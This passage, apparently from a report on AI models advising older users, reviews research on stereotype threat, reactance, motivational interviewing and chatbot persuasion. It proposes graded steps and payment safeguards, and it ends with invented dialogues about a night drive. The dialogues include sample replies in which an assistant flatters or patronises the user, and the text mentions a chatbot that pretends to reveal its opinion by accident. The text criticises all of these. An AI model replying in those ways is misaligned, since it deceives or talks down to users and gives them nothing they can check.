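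The true effect may be smaller, because journals seem to have favoured positive results. In the original analysis, the average effect was 0.42 in published studies and −0.03 in unpublished ones. *Registered Replication Report* describes eight attempts to repeat a well-known experiment on a similar claim, about women and mathematics. The attempts had 1,502 participants in total and found almost no effect on women's scores.

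Newer results for older people are mixed. In *Age-Based Stereotype Threat Mechanisms*, Barber, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 93 people aged 60 to 82 a memory task twice. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83% in the control group, but only from 79% to 80% among people who had heard that the task measured age-related decline. Hearing this had no clear effect on their speed or false alarms, and the researchers warn that earlier estimates of the effects of stereotype threat may be inflated. In *The Impact of Memory Stereotype Threat on Memory and Memory Self-Efficacy*, a study of 66 older adults, Fredriksen, Zucchero and colleagues (2020) found that stereotype threat lowered confidence in memory but not memory scores.

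There is little reason to think that mentioning a user's age will make her drive worse, since only two of the results that Lamont and colleagues pooled concerned driving. But it might lower her confidence without improving her judgement, so an assistant should mention age only when it is relevant. In that case, a plain statement may do less harm than a hint. In the original analysis, hints at the stereotype lowered scores by 0.52 standard deviations, while factual statements about age differences had no clear effect (0.09).

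### Asking before telling

People often resist advice that seems to limit their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people, not specifically older adults, to imagine plans such as eating a burger or buying a larger television. A chatbot then corrected them. Orders beginning "You should not" provoked the most reactance and changed the fewest intentions. Polite suggestions that acknowledged the person's choice worked best, although people found them dull.

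A third version pretended to reveal its opinion by accident. People found it more engaging but less persuasive than the polite version, and pretending this way would also deceive the user.

The blunt chatbot gave orders without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that plain disagreement backfires. Cox and colleagues also cite research in which people complied more with a direct request when it ended with a reminder that they could refuse. An assistant could do the same by saying "I wouldn't drive tonight, but it's your decision."

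Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people with mixed feelings about a change. According to *Virtual Motivational Interviewing (VIMINT) to support physical activity*, the counsellor tries to draw out the person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. The main tools are open questions, affirmations, summaries and reflections, in which the counsellor repeats back what the person seems to be saying. An open question about driving at night would be "What would make a night drive not worth it to you?" rather than "Don't you think it's too risky?", which is an argument phrased as a question.

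Some evidence supports motivational interviewing. *Comparing the effectiveness of an enhanced MOtiVational intErviewing InTervention (MOVE IT)*, a trial plan, cites an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations for diet and exercise across four trials. *State of the Art Physiotherapist-Led Approaches to Safe Aging in Place* describes research in which people were better at keeping up an exercise programme after a year if it included motivational interviewing. But Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, say it is unclear who benefits most.

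The evidence on driving is much thinner. *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies* found only three controlled studies of programmes that help older people stop driving. One used motivational interviewing, but with caregivers of drivers who had cognitive impairment rather than the drivers. All three reported significant benefits but had small samples, high dropout or both.

An assistant should also follow its question with facts that the user can apply, because a question can't replace them. In the finance experiments described earlier, a chatbot that discussed a mistake neutrally made some people more convinced of it. Specific feedback, however, changed investors' stated plans and older drivers' performance.

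### How easily a chatbot can change someone's mind

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave two moral dilemmas to 74 adults aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28 in Japan. In the first, pulling a switch makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. After each person answered both, the researchers showed them videos of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite answers, then asked again.

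| Dilemma | Students who reversed their answer | Older adults who reversed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance, although the older group's ratings shifted significantly further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their answer scored lower on nine of ten tests of thinking. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer. The older group was also more confident in its first answers than the students were, so a confident user is not necessarily hard to persuade.

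The study had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, or that answered twice without hearing any arguments, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with AI. Only nine of the older adults had used a system like ChatGPT before, and the novelty may have impressed them. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so people who changed their minds were not necessarily making a mistake.

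Still, the researchers had prepared arguments for both sides, and about a third of participants reversed their answer in each dilemma. If an assistant can win an argument from either side, winning isn't evidence that it is right. A user who gives way may have understood a good reason, or may just have been unable to think of a reply. The assistant should make sure that its facts are correct, say where they came from and admit what it doesn't know, rather than press harder on the users who most need protection, who may also be the least able to answer back.

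Giving a reason the user can check matters more when the assistant is friendly, because warmth could make a weak reason more welcome. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards of a voice assistant explaining its reminders and emergency alerts. The participants preferred an agreeable manner whichever kind of evidence the assistant cited. Explanations based on current conditions in the home were especially useful in emergencies. The user can check a statement like "The stove has been on for two hours," but not "I'm worried about you."

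### A graded approach

These findings suggest seven steps for an assistant that has doubts about a plan. It should stop as soon as it has no reason to go further. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Example for the night drive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question asked | Give the route and driving time | Many people who ask are capable, and all of them asked for help |
| Ask about the one or two facts that would change the advice | "When did you last drive in the dark?" | Recent experience is better evidence than age or confidence |
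| Give specific information | Explain that night vision can worsen unnoticed | The user can weigh a fact, but "be careful" tells him nothing |
| Offer a check the user can run | As a passenger after dark, see whether he can read road signs as early as the driver can | He may trust his own result more, and the assistant may be wrong |
| Suggest a cheap safeguard | Leave at 9 a.m. | It helps even if they never agree about his eyesight |
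| State disagreement plainly | "I don't think you should drive tonight, because…" | A user can miss a hint, and can't answer a reason nobody has given |
| Decline to take part | Refuse to plan the drive | Some harms are too grave to assist, and the user can't accept a risk on other people's behalf |

Meng and colleagues distinguish safeguards that keep people involved in a decision from those that reduce risk by restricting the system. An assistant needs the strongest evidence before it restricts what it will do for the user.

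The assistant should move up sooner if the possible harm is severe or irreversible. A user can return an unwanted kettle, but usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster. Danger to other people also justifies moving up. So do signs of confusion, such as contradictory answers, because facts and checks may not help someone who can't keep track of them. In an emergency, the assistant should skip the early steps. If a user has chest pain, the assistant should begin by telling them to call an ambulance.

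An assistant should not press a doubt harder just because the user is older. Age can affect which question it asks first, since eye problems become more common with age, but it should base its next step on the user's answer. The user's irritation is not a reason to press harder either, because capable people also dislike having their abilities questioned. Once the assistant has stated its disagreement, it should raise the matter again only if it learns something new.

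### Advising and acting

Advice such as a driving route has no effect until the user follows it, but some assistants can now act without waiting for the user. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. A user can ignore bad advice, but may not learn of a bad payment until the money has gone. The same doubt therefore justifies more caution before acting than before advising. Declining to make a payment is also milder than it sounds if the user can still make it himself.

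The first safeguard is to confirm what the user meant, since older people's requests are more likely to contain the vague references that *ElderBench* tests. "Send Anna the usual" could mean $40 for a granddaughter or $400 for a cleaner. A good confirmation states the amount, the recipient and whether the user can undo the payment. Asking about every purchase will teach people to press "yes" without reading, so agents should ask only before unusual or irreversible actions.

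A user's confirmation shows only that the agent has understood the request. A man who believes a fraudster will gladly confirm the payment. A delay may help him more, because fraudsters rely on rushing their victims, and a day gives him time to talk to his bank. But a delay can also make someone miss a flight or pay the rent late. Delays suit large payments to new recipients, whatever the user's age, and work best if the user has agreed to them beforehand.

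### Limits that users set in advance

An describes "control autonomy", which means that older people can configure an agent to suit their preferences. A 70-year-old woman might tell her agent to wait a day before sending more than $1,000 to anyone new. She knows why she chose the limit, and nobody has had to judge her abilities.

People can make similar arrangements with each other. In an advance driving directive, a driver names someone they trust to tell them when to stop driving. The directive usually has no legal force, but a son named in one can begin the conversation with "you asked me to tell you". A review cited by Sasaki and colleagues recommends that drivers prepare in advance for stopping and make concrete plans for getting around afterwards.

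A planned handover of finances can happen in stages. A daughter might first see her mother's statements, then pay the bills, and take over the investments only after a sign they have agreed on, such as two missed payments. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney can give her the legal authority. Her mother can revoke it while she has the capacity to do so.

Honoring an earlier limit is difficult when the person later objects. Suppose that at 79, the woman who set the $1,000 limit tells her agent to remove it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that decisions people make while competent should still govern their care if they develop dementia, because those decisions express how they want their whole lives to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a person with dementia has current interests, which her earlier self may not have foreseen.

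Both sides assume that somebody knows she has lost capacity, but an agent doesn't know this. If she still has capacity, she is entitled to change her mind, and objecting to the limit doesn't prove she needs it. One compromise is to let her remove the limit at any time, subject to a waiting period she chose when she set it up. A three-day wait would thwart a fraudster pressing her on the phone and would be a minor inconvenience to a capable woman. It would not protect someone who gave the same mistaken instruction every day. Protecting that person would require someone with legal authority to act for her.

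As with a trusted contact, the agent should remind her of the limit from time to time. But it has no similar way to enforce a driving directive. It can show her what she wrote, but she can still drive.

### Illustrations: three conversations

These conversations are invented. Each begins with the message from the three drivers: "I'm 78 and I'm fine to drive four hours at night."

The assistant gives the capable driver a route and asks when she last made a long drive in the dark. "Last Thursday, on the same road," she writes. "I stop halfway for coffee." The assistant adds a café near the halfway point and doesn't mention her driving again.

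A patronising assistant might have written, "Still driving at 78, good for you! But we don't want to take chances with our eyes, do we, dear? Let's ask the family to take us." The reply uses a pet name, a tag question and "we" in place of "you". The word "still" makes the compliment sound surprised. The assistant has no evidence except her age, gives her no information, and assumes she has relatives who are free to drive her.

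The mistaken driver answers the same question, "Not since the winter before last, but I've been driving for 60 years and I don't need a lecture." The assistant replies, "Fair enough. Night vision can get worse while daytime sight stays much the same, so people who rarely drive after dark may not notice. Next time someone drives you at night, you could check whether you can read the signs as early as they can. If you left at nine tomorrow morning, you'd be there by about one."

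He objects, "My eyes are fine. I'm going tonight." The assistant says, "It's your decision, but I think going tonight is a mistake. You haven't driven in the dark for nearly two years, and this trip is four hours of it, with other people on the road. I can't test your eyes, so I could be wrong. Do you need to be there before one?" He doesn't, and he leaves in the morning.

If the user had insisted, the assistant should still have given him the route, with places to rest. Two winters without night driving are a reason for doubt, but they don't prove he can't see. If he had said an optician told him not to drive at night, the assistant should have declined to plan the drive.

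A flattering assistant might have told him, "After 60 years behind the wheel, nobody knows your limits better than you. Enjoy the open road!" He would probably have liked this reply. But his experience doesn't show how well he sees now, and the reply repeats his own claim as if a second source had confirmed it.

The driver with dementia says she last drove at night a week ago and had no trouble. At first the assistant has as much reason to help her as it had to help the capable driver, so it gives her the route. Over the next 20 minutes she asks for the route twice more. She also mentions that she got lost on the way home from the chemist and had to ring her sister.

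The user now shows signs of confusion, and her driving could endanger other people, so the assistant goes straight to the last two steps. "You've asked me for this route three times tonight," it says. "You also told me you got lost coming home from the chemist. I don't think you should drive tonight, so I won't help plan the drive. Would you like to ring your sister?" It uses short sentences and offers one choice. It doesn't tell her that she has dementia or contact her sister without asking.

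Once she has answered, the assistant suggests that she tell a doctor about getting lost, and says that she needs medical help tonight if the confusion came on suddenly. She may not remember any of this in the morning, so the assistant offers to help her write a note for the doctor in her own words. If she had never mentioned the chemist, the assistant would have had reason to ask another question after three requests for the same route, but not to refuse, and she might have set off.
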